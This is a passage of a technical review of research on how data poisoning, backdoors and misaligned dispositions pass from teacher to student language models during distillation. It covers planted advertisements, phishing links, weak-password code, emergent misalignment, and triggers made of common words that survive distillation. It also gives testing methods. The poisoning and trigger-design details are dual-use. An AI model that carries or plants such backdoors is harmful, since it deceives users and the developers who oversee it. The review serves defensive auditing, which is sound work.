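| Broad | Unseen tasks | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Scoped | Product-review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Scoped | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The clean teachers and students never advertised Gibble.

In the broad version, the teacher advertised in about one in 18 answers on unseen tasks, while its student advertised in one in three. The teacher would have looked fairly safe to a tester who used only those tasks.

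In the scoped version, the researchers had chosen the other tasks at random, so these might all have been too unlike product reviews to reveal leakage. They therefore tested ten more similar tasks. Five involved summarising other material, such as articles and film reviews. The other five concerned products, and included summarising descriptions of food and judging whether a review was positive. Neither model mentioned Gibble on any of them. With no mentions in 500 prompts, the true rate could still be about half a percent, but leakage on the scale of the broad version would have been obvious.

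### Why the student advertised more widely than its teacher

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that "Gibble" is often among the 64 most probable next tokens while a poisoned model writes its answer, but never while a clean model does. This helps explain why poisoned models advertise so often, but not why the student advertises on more tasks than its teacher. Counting the examples each model trained on gives a likely reason. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the teacher advertised as often on the distillation prompts as on the test prompts.

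| Model | Training examples with the advertisement | Tasks with it | Tasks without it | Rate on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad teacher | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) | up to 10 | 20 | 5.6% |
| Broad student | about 3,460 of 5,000 (69%) | up to 10 | few or none | 33.4% |
| Scoped teacher | 25 of 10,000 (0.25%) | 1 | 20 | 0.0% |
| Scoped student | about 347 of 5,000 (7%) | 1 | 9 | 0.0% |

The broad teacher's training data contained the advertisement in one example in 200, and included 20 tasks on which the right answer never contained it. Its student was trained on the teacher's answers, more than two thirds of which contained the advertisement, probably on every task in the distillation set. Those answers gave no sign that advertisements did not belong on some tasks. A rule such as "finish by recommending a Gibble product" fits that data well and applies just as easily to a new task.

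The scoped student's training data contained much better evidence that the advertising was limited to one task. About 347 of the 500 product-review summaries contained the advertisement, but none of the 4,500 answers on the other nine tasks did. If the student had advertised on every task, its training loss would have been high on 90% of the data.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation. The student normally started from a version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions, so it had seen many answers without advertisements. When the researchers started from the pre-trained model instead, the rate on unseen tasks rose from 36.6% to 50.6%, while the rate on the distillation tasks hardly changed, from 70.4% to 72.8%. The pre-trained model, which had seen fewer ordinary answers, seems to have generalised more from the teacher's answers.

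However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the ad-free tasks, because the students are also smaller than their teachers and were trained on far more advertisements. A direct test would keep the same broad teacher and expand the distillation set with tasks on which that teacher rarely advertises. If the explanation is right, the student should advertise less often on unseen tasks.

The teacher's 20 ordinary tasks did not overlap with the student's ten, and all the doctored examples came from the student's tasks. The 25 doctored summaries therefore seem to have been the only product-review summaries in the teacher's training set. Since every example of that task contained the advertisement, a rate of 69% from 25 examples is less surprising. If the set had also included 500 ordinary product-review summaries, under 5% of the examples for that task would have contained the advertisement,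 and the teacher would probably have advertised much less often, but the experiments did not test this.

The design also assumes that the attacker can obtain prompts like those the developer will use for distillation. This is plausible for common tasks such as summarising reviews, but less so for a specialised product. If a developer has records of where the teacher's training data came from, the first tasks to test are those for which one supplier provided nearly all the examples.

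### Other models and other behaviours

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated both versions with models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, including pairs whose teacher and student came from different families. The table shows these results alongside the Gemma averages given above.

| Teacher and student | Broad version, unseen tasks | Scoped version, target task | Scoped version, other tasks (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
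| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 5.6% → 33.4% | 69.4% → 76.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-14B to Qwen2-7B | 1.6% → 38.0% | 93.2% → 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-14B to Gemma2-2B | 1.6% → 46.8% | 93.2% → 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma2-9B to Qwen2-7B | 4.4% → 44.8% | 55.6% → 74.6% | 0.2% |

The pattern is the same in all four pairs. The student picked up the Gibble advertisement even when the teacher came from a different model family. By contrast, a preference for owls hidden in number lists usually passes only between models with the same base. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* also found substantially stronger transfer within a model family for a bias that the text did not express openly. The Gibble advertisement probably passes between families because it appears in plain words, which a student can imitate without sharing any of the teacher's internal structure.

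The researchers tested five other behaviours, using Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student. One was adding a phishing link. Two affected the content of an answer without relying on a fixed phrase, by setting children's poems in the United States and by recommending a meat dish in summaries of recipe reviews. The last two affected code, by making generated passwords easier to guess and by importing an unverified software library. The researchers trained all the models' weights in these tests, so the transfer did not depend on LoRA, the low-rank method used in the main experiments.

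| Behaviour on its intended task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Gibble advertisement | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Phishing link | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Poems set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat recommendation | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Weak passwords | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

In each row, the Qwen student closed about half of the gap between the teacher's rate and 100% (43% to 55%). The researchers do not mention this pattern, and the Gemma student closed only about a quarter of the gap. But the Qwen pattern suggests that the student learned the behaviour as the normal way to do the task and reproduced only some of the teacher's exceptions.

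Greedy decoding, which both models used in the main experiments, may contribute because it always selects the most probable next token. If the student cannot distinguish the product reviews that trigger the teacher's advertising from those that don't, it might give the advertisement a probability of about 0.69 on all of them. Under greedy decoding, it would then advertise every time.

A comparison of four decoding methods gives this idea some support. The student's lead over its teacher was 10.2 points when both picked the most probable token, and 12.0 points with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence of tokens. The lead was smaller, at 4.6 and 8.0 points, with two methods that choose tokens partly at random. However, the idea cannot explain the meat recommendations. That teacher made them less than half the time, so a student that always picked the likelier option should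 have made them less often than the teacher, but the actual student made them far more often.

For the phishing link, the researchers measured how far the behaviour spread across tasks as well as how often it occurred. In the broad version, the rate on unseen tasks rose from 5.6% in the teacher to 32.0% in the student. In the scoped version, both models stayed at 0.0% on other tasks. The researchers don't report this breakdown for the poems, the meat recommendations or the two coding behaviours, so the evidence that a scoped behaviour stays confined covers only two of the six behaviours, both of which insert a fixed string. A tendency such as favouring one country might have less definite limits.

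Adding more doctored examples changed how often the models advertised, but not whether the advertising was scoped or broad. With 0.75% of the teacher's training set doctored, the broad student's advertising rate reached about 80% on the distillation tasks and as high as 43.5% on unseen tasks. In the scoped version, the same level of poisoning produced a rate above 80% on product reviews and 0.0% on other tasks. The rate on other tasks also stayed at 0.0% when training used fewer than the usual ten passes through the data.

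### How strong the evidence is

The increase on unseen tasks is large compared with the variation between runs. In the main experiment, the teacher's and student's rates differed by 27.8 points, while the teacher's rate varied by ±2.8 points and the student's by ±6.1. Across the four pairs of models and the phishing link, the difference was between 26 and 45 points.

The evidence for amplification on the target task is weaker. In the main experiment, the student's rate there was 7.5 points higher than the teacher's, but the teacher's rate varied by ±9.8 and the student's by ±7.2, so three runs cannot distinguish the difference from chance. Better evidence comes from 12 comparisons with other models or behaviours, covering both the target task and the tasks in the distillation set. The student had the higher rate in all of them. Several of these comparisons share a teacher, so they are not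 all independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Chaudhari and colleagues also report that the advertisement appeared 6 to 29 times more often in students than in teachers on unseen tasks. The upper figure comes from dividing 46.8% by 1.6%. If the teacher's rate came from 500 prompts, 1.6% is eight advertisements, and the uncertainty in that count alone would allow any ratio between about 15 and 58. A ratio also makes a student look worse when its teacher rarely produces the advertisement. The difference of 45 percentage points is more stable and better reflects what users would encounter.

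The paper's claim about logit-based distillation needs a similar correction. The researchers trained a student on the teacher's 128 highest scores at each position and concluded that this transfers the advertisement more effectively than training on text. The advertisement rate did rise by 4.2 points on the target task and from 70.4% to 72.2% on the distillation tasks, but a table in the appendix shows that it fell from 36.6% to 32.8% on unseen tasks. None of these changes is large compared with the variation between runs, so the experiment gives no good reason to expect logit-based distillation to spread a broad behaviour further than text-based distillation does. The teacher's text already contained thousands of advertisements, so its probabilities may have added little.

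The 0.2% in the table of model pairs is the only case of leakage in the scoped experiments. It is one response in 500, from a Qwen student whose Gemma teacher had a rate of 0.0%. A single response could be a fluke or a sign of a rare but repeatable behaviour. In a real audit, the tester should read the response and then run more prompts from the same task to find out quickly which it was.

Scoring by the word "Gibble" creates a larger uncertainty. It almost rules out false alarms, but it could miss a looser version of the habit that leaked without the brand name. In one published answer, the teacher was asked to summarise a complaint about air filters and advised the customer to buy genuine filters made for the machine. The teacher had learned to add shopping advice, but this answer counted as clean because it did not name Gibble. If a scoped student had added similar advice to summaries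 of films or food, the reported rate would still have been 0.0%. A tester should therefore score both the exact behaviour and a looser form of it, such as recommending any product the user did not ask about.

The score also has to cover the whole response. On an unseen yes-or-no task, the broad student correctly answered "No", then added a paragraph promoting a Gibble writing tool. A program that scores only the first word would have marked this answer correct and missed the advertisement. This may be one reason Chaudhari and colleagues found that poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on a standard knowledge test.

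All these models are small by current standards, at 2 to 14 billion parameters, and 5,000 examples is a small distillation set. A larger student might learn the teacher's exceptions better and amplify the behaviour less. It might also need fewer examples to pick up the behaviour. The experiments cannot show whether either is true, and nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated them.

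### Amplification in other kinds of distillation

Other research shows that students can have a fault more strongly than their teachers, though it studied different behaviours and used different methods. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for stopping a model from relying on spurious correlations, cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. After distillation, many students relied on these cues more than their teachers did. The teacher's correction carried over best when the two models were similar in complexity. This resembles the Gibble results in that the student kept a simple rule but applied it less selectively than the teacher did.

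*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's mistakes, and that this effect grows as the student relies more on the teacher's signal. The finding is about how closely the student copies particular errors, not how many errors it makes overall. This is a reason to test the student on tasks the teacher is known to do badly, even if the student's average accuracy looks good.

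In on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own answers, the student can develop a fault that never appears in the teacher's answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that became severely repetitive in 38% of its responses, compared with none of its teacher's. The student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its responses, and the teacher in 2.1%. The teacher gave higher scores to the student's long, repetitive answers. With a different teacher, which favoured correct and shorter answers, the student improved and showed no severe repetition. A tester who screened only for behaviours seen in the first teacher's answers would have had no reason to check its student for repetition.

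However, students do not always amplify a teacher's behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues distilled teachers that almost always refused when a trigger was present, and the student models inherited little of this behaviour through text. The scoped advertisement was confined to one task but still appeared in hundreds of the distillation answers.

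## Predicting whether a behaviour will spread or stay confined

The Gibble advertisement stayed confined to product-review summaries when all the poisoned examples came from that task. But after Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Text-based distillation is a form of fine-tuning, so if a teacher misbehaves on one task, its student could misbehave only on that task or more broadly.

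### Variety and contrast in the training data

The insecure-code data contained no examples of good conduct, whereas nine of the ten tasks in the scoped Gibble student's distillation set had no advertisements. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of mixing good examples with misaligned ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o's misconduct spread beyond recipes, but only to subjects connected with the sea. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

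The clean examples don't have to resemble the bad ones to confine the behaviour. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain a related effect with a simple regression model, in which training divides the credit for a behaviour among the features of the prompts it accompanies. We can apply the same idea to tasks. Suppose a model's score for a behaviour on task $i$ is $c + t_i$, where $c$ is a weight shared by all tasks and $t_i$ belongs to that task alone. In training, the behaviour appears on $k$ tasks, where the score should be 1, and is absent from $q$ others, where it should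 be 0. If training fits these scores with the smallest possible weights, it minimises

$$c^2 + k(1-c)^2 + q\,c^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{k}{1+k+q}.$$

An unseen task has no weight of its own, so its score is $c$. The table applies this formula to the Gibble experiments, assuming the broad advertisement appeared on all ten of the student's tasks.

| Model | Tasks with the advertisement ($k$) | Tasks without it ($q$) | $c$ | Measured rate on other tasks |
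|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad student | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 33.4% |
| Broad teacher | 10 | 20 | 0.32 | 5.6% |
| Scoped student | 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.0% |
| Scoped teacher | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0% |

The toy model puts the four cases in the right order, but this is weak evidence because the model was fitted after the fact, and its scores are not rates. Adding tasks with the behaviour raises $c$ and adding tasks without it lowers $c$, so variety and contrast have opposite effects. For a single task with no clean examples, as in the insecure code data, $c$ is 0.5. Such data therefore don't determine whether the behaviour will spread, and some other factor must.

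Clean examples can also make a behaviour stronger within its scope. Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on both sets gave German answers to 72.0% of conversational questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that mentioned another name or no name. Training longer on the original lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many lists for Michael produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

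In the regression model, let $a$ be the weight for the number task and $b$ the weight for the name. The lists for Michael require only that $a + b = 1$, and training may put nearly all the weight on $a$. A conversational question that mentions Michael then scores close to zero, because it doesn't involve the number task. The clean lists require $a = 0$, so $b$ must be 1.

The effect also occurs without a teacher. After fine-tuning on 600 requests from Michael, answered with obsolete names of American birds, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%. But contrast is not always necessary. In one run, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's lists, without any clean ones, answered Michael in German 74.0% of the time.

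Clean examples can confine a bad behaviour to certain requests only if something in the prompts distinguishes those requests from the rest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of request, apparently with nothing in the prompts to separate them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The correct answers in these mixtures could lower the proportion of bad ones, but they could not limit the bad behaviour to particular requests. A developer who finds bad answers in a distillation set should therefore check how many there are and what the prompts that led to them have in common.

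### Habits and dispositions

A behaviour may also spread because of what it implies about the writer. Betley and colleagues tested this with a second set of insecure code, in which the user asked for the flaws for educational purposes. The answers had similar flaws, but an honest assistant could have written them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither this set nor secure code produced broad misalignment. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational set was misaligned when a question contained cues from the training prompts.

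Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features, to see what had changed. One feature that became more active normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They proposed that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, which also brings out the character's other behaviour.

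Experiments on other models support this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

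A helpful assistant could plausibly recommend a product, so strengthening a dishonest or malicious character would do little to make the training answers containing the Gibble advertisement more probable. This would explain why the advertisement stayed confined to one task, while training on insecure code affected behaviour on other tasks. But the two experiments also differ in their models, numbers of examples and amounts of clean data. Nobody appears to have compared a habit with a disposition while holding all of these constant, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

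There are also doubts about emergent misalignment itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

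### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and behave well otherwise. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model fits the data, and stable if the fit survives small disturbances. Training that favours small changes would then arrive at the general solution, even though both fit the data.

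Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B repeatedly on risky financial advice and searched for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better on general questions. With 24 test questions, some pairs of runs differed by up to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more, the largest difference was about 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement was sampling noise. This result is consistent with training strongly favouring the general solution, but it covers only one model, one dataset and low-rank training.

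The tendency to generalise broadly also persists when the training signal contains very little information. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers in a few fields, and broad misalignment appeared again. The reward is a single number for each answer, which cannot describe a whole character. They infer that the model already had a representation of general misconduct that was easy to activate.

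However, training can also find the harder solution. The poisoned fish recipes produced conditional misconduct because general misconduct would have fit the safe recipes poorly. The relative ease of the two solutions matters most when the distillation set has no contrasting safe examples.

### How the teacher and the prompts affect spread

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on fixed datasets. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, also tested distillation. They paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained each teacher to misbehave on one combination, then distilled that teacher into a student that started from the same original model. The distillation prompts were harmless, and a filter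 removed misaligned answers in text-based and logit-based distillation.

Misalignment spread more readily across subjects than across tasks, both in direct fine-tuning and in distillation. A student distilled from a teacher that gives bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. A tester who knows where the teacher misbehaves should try the same task on new subjects before trying new tasks on the same subject.

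Prompts also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to misbehave. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful recommendation, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage allows little misbehaviour except an incoherent answer. Prompts that a judge model rated as giving more opportunity had higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. A low rate on maths summaries could therefore reflect the prompts rather than a limit on how far the behaviour spreads.

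The researchers next kept the teachers fixed and changed the distillation prompts. The table gives the average misalignment rate of the Llama 3.1 8B students. The rate was 83.3% for their teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

| Method | Prompts on many subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit-based | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Maths problems transferred much less misalignment, even though there were about six times as many of them. The student's misconduct still spread beyond mathematics, since these rates were measured on questions about medicine and sport.

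Another experiment trained Qwen3-14B students to match one teacher's probabilities on answers written by a different misaligned model. When the teacher had learned to misbehave in medical tutoring, its student gave misaligned answers to financial tutoring questions 45.2% of the time after training on answers from a medical-tutoring model, and 42.8% after training on answers from a sports-summary model. When the teacher had learned to misbehave in sports summaries, the corresponding rates were 5.8% and 10.5%. The students' pattern of misconduct depended on the teacher, and which model wrote the training answers made little difference.

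Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears in the student, and the data determine how much of it transfers. This seems right when the models share a base and the trait passes through answers that do not show it. It does not hold for visible demonstrations, since the broad Gibble student advertised on unseen tasks far more often than its teacher. A tester can use the teacher's profile as a first guess, but should expect the student to go beyond it if the distillation answers show the behaviour.

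### A disposition that crossed model families

*Imprinting* tested whether a disposition could pass through correct answers to ordinary questions when students had different base models from their teachers. The researchers used 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision, to make a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each of two teacher models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. All versions answered science and engineering questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once. They trained three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on the answers to those questions.

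The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model avoids the harm. The table shows the results for the Qwen3-32B teachers and the two students with the largest effects.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
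|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The two altered teachers differed by 31.4 points. After ordinary text-based distillation, their students differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B (88% of the teachers' difference) and 23.5 points for Granite (75%). This is a large transfer from text about science, particularly for Granite, which belongs to a different model family.

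In the on-policy version, the differences fell to 7.4 and 9.1 points but remained statistically significant. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher behaved almost identically to the student of the unaltered teacher, so only the harm-accepting disposition clearly transferred to Qwen2.5-7B. The two methods used different sets of questions, so the smaller differences don't show that on-policy distillation is safer. Askin and colleagues found more transfer from on-policy distillation than from distillation on text when the models shared a base.

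The effect also depended on which teacher was paired with which student. The two altered Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, but their students differed less. Ministral-8B showed the expected pattern more weakly, and Granite barely changed. Since Granite had readily picked up the disposition from Qwen3-32B, neither the student nor the size of the difference between teachers can explain the result alone. The researchers did not find the cause, so a developer cannot assume that a student that barely picked up a disposition from one teacher will respond the same way to another.

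The disposition spread to new situations but did not affect every kind of safety behaviour. In a separate test, where agents could choose a tool whose name made its harmful purpose explicit, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose that tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the Qwen2.5-7B students of the harm-accepting and unaltered teachers complied at nearly the same rate (20.5% and 21.0%). The teachers' own results on this test had barely changed. A disposition can therefore spread across subjects but stay confined to one kind of decision, and a tester who checked only refusals would have missed this one.

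As with the number lists, divergence tokens carried part of the effect. They made up about 2% of the answers, and excluding them from training reduced the difference between students by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with excluding random tokens. Part of the difference remained, which shows that a disposition can also spread through other tokens.

### Spread to related traits

A trait can also change as it passes to the student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal, city or tree. They trained students with the same base model on unrelated outputs and measured how the students' preferences changed for every trait in the category. Their trait-transfer matrix has a row for each teacher trait $z$ and a column for each possible answer $z'$. Each entry is

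$$SL(z, z') = \text{average over questions of } \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the student's probabilities of giving that answer before and after training.

For example, suppose a student initially names emerald as its favourite colour 1% of the time and green 5% of the time. After training on the outputs of an emerald-loving teacher, it names them 2% and 20% of the time. After training on the outputs of a green-loving teacher, the figures are 1% and 30%. These invented numbers give the following matrix:

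| Teacher's colour | Change for "emerald" | Change for "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald | $\log(2/1) = 0.69$ | $\log(20/5) = 1.39$ |
| Green | $\log(1/1) = 0$ | $\log(30/5) = 1.79$ |

A tester who asked the first student only about emerald would find a small change and miss the larger one. The matrix also need not be symmetric. In this example, the emerald teacher promotes green, but the green teacher does not promote emerald.

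Real results can be more lopsided. When the teacher expressed a love of vermilion, the student's final gain over a control student was 10.89 for red and 6.21 for scarlet, but only 0.16 for vermilion. On average, "vermilion" became about 1.2 times as probable, while "scarlet" became roughly 500 times as probable.

The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental condition, compared with the 3.3% expected if all 30 candidate traits had an equal chance. In the other 75.3%, a different trait gained more. Transfer is therefore specific enough to detect, but it often doesn't reproduce the exact trait. In all 30 conditions, gains were larger among traits related to the teacher's, such as colours of a similar hue.

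The direction of spread is partly predictable. The best predictor was the effect of adding the teacher prompt's steering vector to the original model, which correlated with the matrix at 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings, but it can be calculated only for a trait that is already suspected. A control student also needs the same number of training steps as the student it is compared with, because the effects change during training. Early in training on colours, students of nearly all the teachers moved away from blue, the original model's usual answer, and the effects became specific to each teacher only later.

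The table brings these conditions together. "Both" means that researchers have tested the condition in distillation and in fine-tuning without a teacher.

| Condition | Likely effect | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears on many tasks, with few clean ones | Spread to unseen tasks | Distillation, without isolating the cause |
| Clean examples differ from the bad ones in a recognisable way | Confinement, sometimes with a stronger effect inside the scope | Both |
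| The behaviour suggests a generally harmful character | Spread to unrelated conduct | Fine-tuning only |
| The general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one | Spread when the data contain no contrast | Fine-tuning only |
| A new prompt shares the task on which the teacher misbehaved | Spread across subjects | Both |
| The distillation prompts are far from the teacher's misconduct | Less transfer, but no clear confinement | Distillation |
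| The student already represents closely related traits | Spread to a neighbouring trait | Distillation with a shared base model |

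## Testing whether a triggered behaviour survives distillation

Tests on ordinary tasks will usually miss a backdoor, but a tester who has a candidate trigger, perhaps because someone found a backdoor in the teacher, can check the student for it directly. In such checks, some backdoors disappeared even when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, while another passed to its students through lists of numbers alone.

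### How to run the test

The tester takes a set of ordinary prompts, inserts the trigger into a copy of each, and gives both versions to the teacher, the student and the base model from which the student started. For each model $M$, the effect of the trigger on the behaviour rate is

$$E_M = r_M(\text{with trigger}) - r_M(\text{without trigger}).$$

Writing $T$, $S$ and $B$ for the teacher, student and base model, the share of the backdoor that survived is

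$$s = \frac{E_S - E_B}{E_T - E_B}.$$

Mansurov and colleagues trained a Gemma-4B teacher to refuse any request containing the number 86465. Inserting the number raised the refusal rate by 97.5 points in the teacher, 40.0 points in one of its students and 4.0 points in the base model. Subtracting the base model's increase leaves 93.5 points for the teacher and 36.0 for the student, so about 39% of the effect survived distillation.

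The test needs the base model because a stray string can change a model's behaviour even without a backdoor, as the 4.0 points show. Other triggers may be far more disruptive. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that many earlier attacks on distillation relied on triggers strong enough to mislead a model that nobody had tampered with. A test without the base model would have counted that effect as a surviving backdoor.

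The teacher's result shows how strong the backdoor was before distillation. If the teacher's backdoor barely works, a student that behaves normally is weak evidence that distillation removes backdoors.

The tester should also report how often the student misbehaves without the trigger. If it misbehaves equally often with and without the trigger, $E_S$ is zero, but the behaviour may have become broad instead of disappearing. To find out whether the behaviour came from the teacher's backdoor, the tester needs to compare the student with a clean student.

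A result holds only for the conditions of the test, so the tester should record whether the student trained on text or on probabilities, and which system prompts were used in training and testing. A transferred trait can depend on those prompts, as the preference for wolves did. The tester should also search the distillation set for the trigger. Sumit and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma students could learn a backdoor from 150 triggered examples without any teacher, so a positive test after such training would not show that the teacher's backdoor had survived.

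### Rare strings and common words

Early work on image classifiers suggested that distillation removes most backdoors. *INK* (2023) tested four ordinary backdoors under several kinds of distillation, and they usually failed to reach the student. Backdoors did transfer when an attacker designed the trigger to survive distillation. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) demonstrated this for images, and *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported transfer of over 80% for language models that classify text. Both papers assumed that the attacker knew the data the developer would use for distillation.

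In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested models that write free text. They started with six existing backdoors in Llama 2 teachers, each of which made the model answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions, and then gave the models 300 harmful requests. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers 10.3% to 93.3% of the time, but every student stayed below 6%. The trigger never raised a student's rate by more than 3 percentage points.

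Some of the six results are more informative than others. The trigger raised one teacher's rate by only 5.3 points, so its student had almost nothing to inherit. The most convincing case is the teacher whose rate rose from 12.7% to 93.3% with the trigger, because its student's rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.0%.

De Muri and colleagues attribute these failures to the rarity of the triggers, which appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so the student had few chances to learn how the trigger changed the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers made triggers from common words, the backdoors often survived. One of these words alone did not set off the behaviour, so the teacher's answers looked normal, but it made the behaviour slightly more probable, and the student learned from that change. Removing the prompts that contained these words weakened the transfer, and restoring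 them gradually strengthened it again, which is good evidence for this explanation.

The table shows the common-word results for three pairs of models and two behaviours. Each cell gives the behaviour rate without the trigger, then with it.

| Behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Effect in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 3.1% → 96.3% | 5.1% → 25.3% | 20.2 points |
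| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3% → 98.4% | 45.3% → 63.3% | 18.0 points |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 to Mistral | 4.0% → 98.1% | 21.1% → 20.7% | −0.4 points |
| Replies in French | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 4.1% → 89.8% | 1.9% → 62.8% | 60.9 points |
| Replies in French | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 2.8% → 82.9% | 1.7% → 49.7% | 48.0 points |
| Replies in French | Llama 2 to Mistral | 4.1% → 89.8% | 3.3% → 68.6% | 65.3 points |

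The French replies remained conditional on the trigger in all three pairs, including the one that crossed model families, but the harmful answers did not. The Mistral student answered about a fifth of the harmful requests with or without the trigger, so a tester who used only triggered prompts would have wrongly concluded that part of the backdoor had survived. The trigger still had some effect on the Qwen student, but that student had become unsafe even without it.

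De Muri and colleagues attribute these students' unsafe behaviour to their poisoned teachers. That may be right, but the paper reports no results for students of clean teachers for these two pairs, and ordinary distillation can also damage safety training. In their Llama 3 experiments, students of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests after training on general instructions and about 20% after training on maths problems.

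### The same backdoor through text and through probabilities

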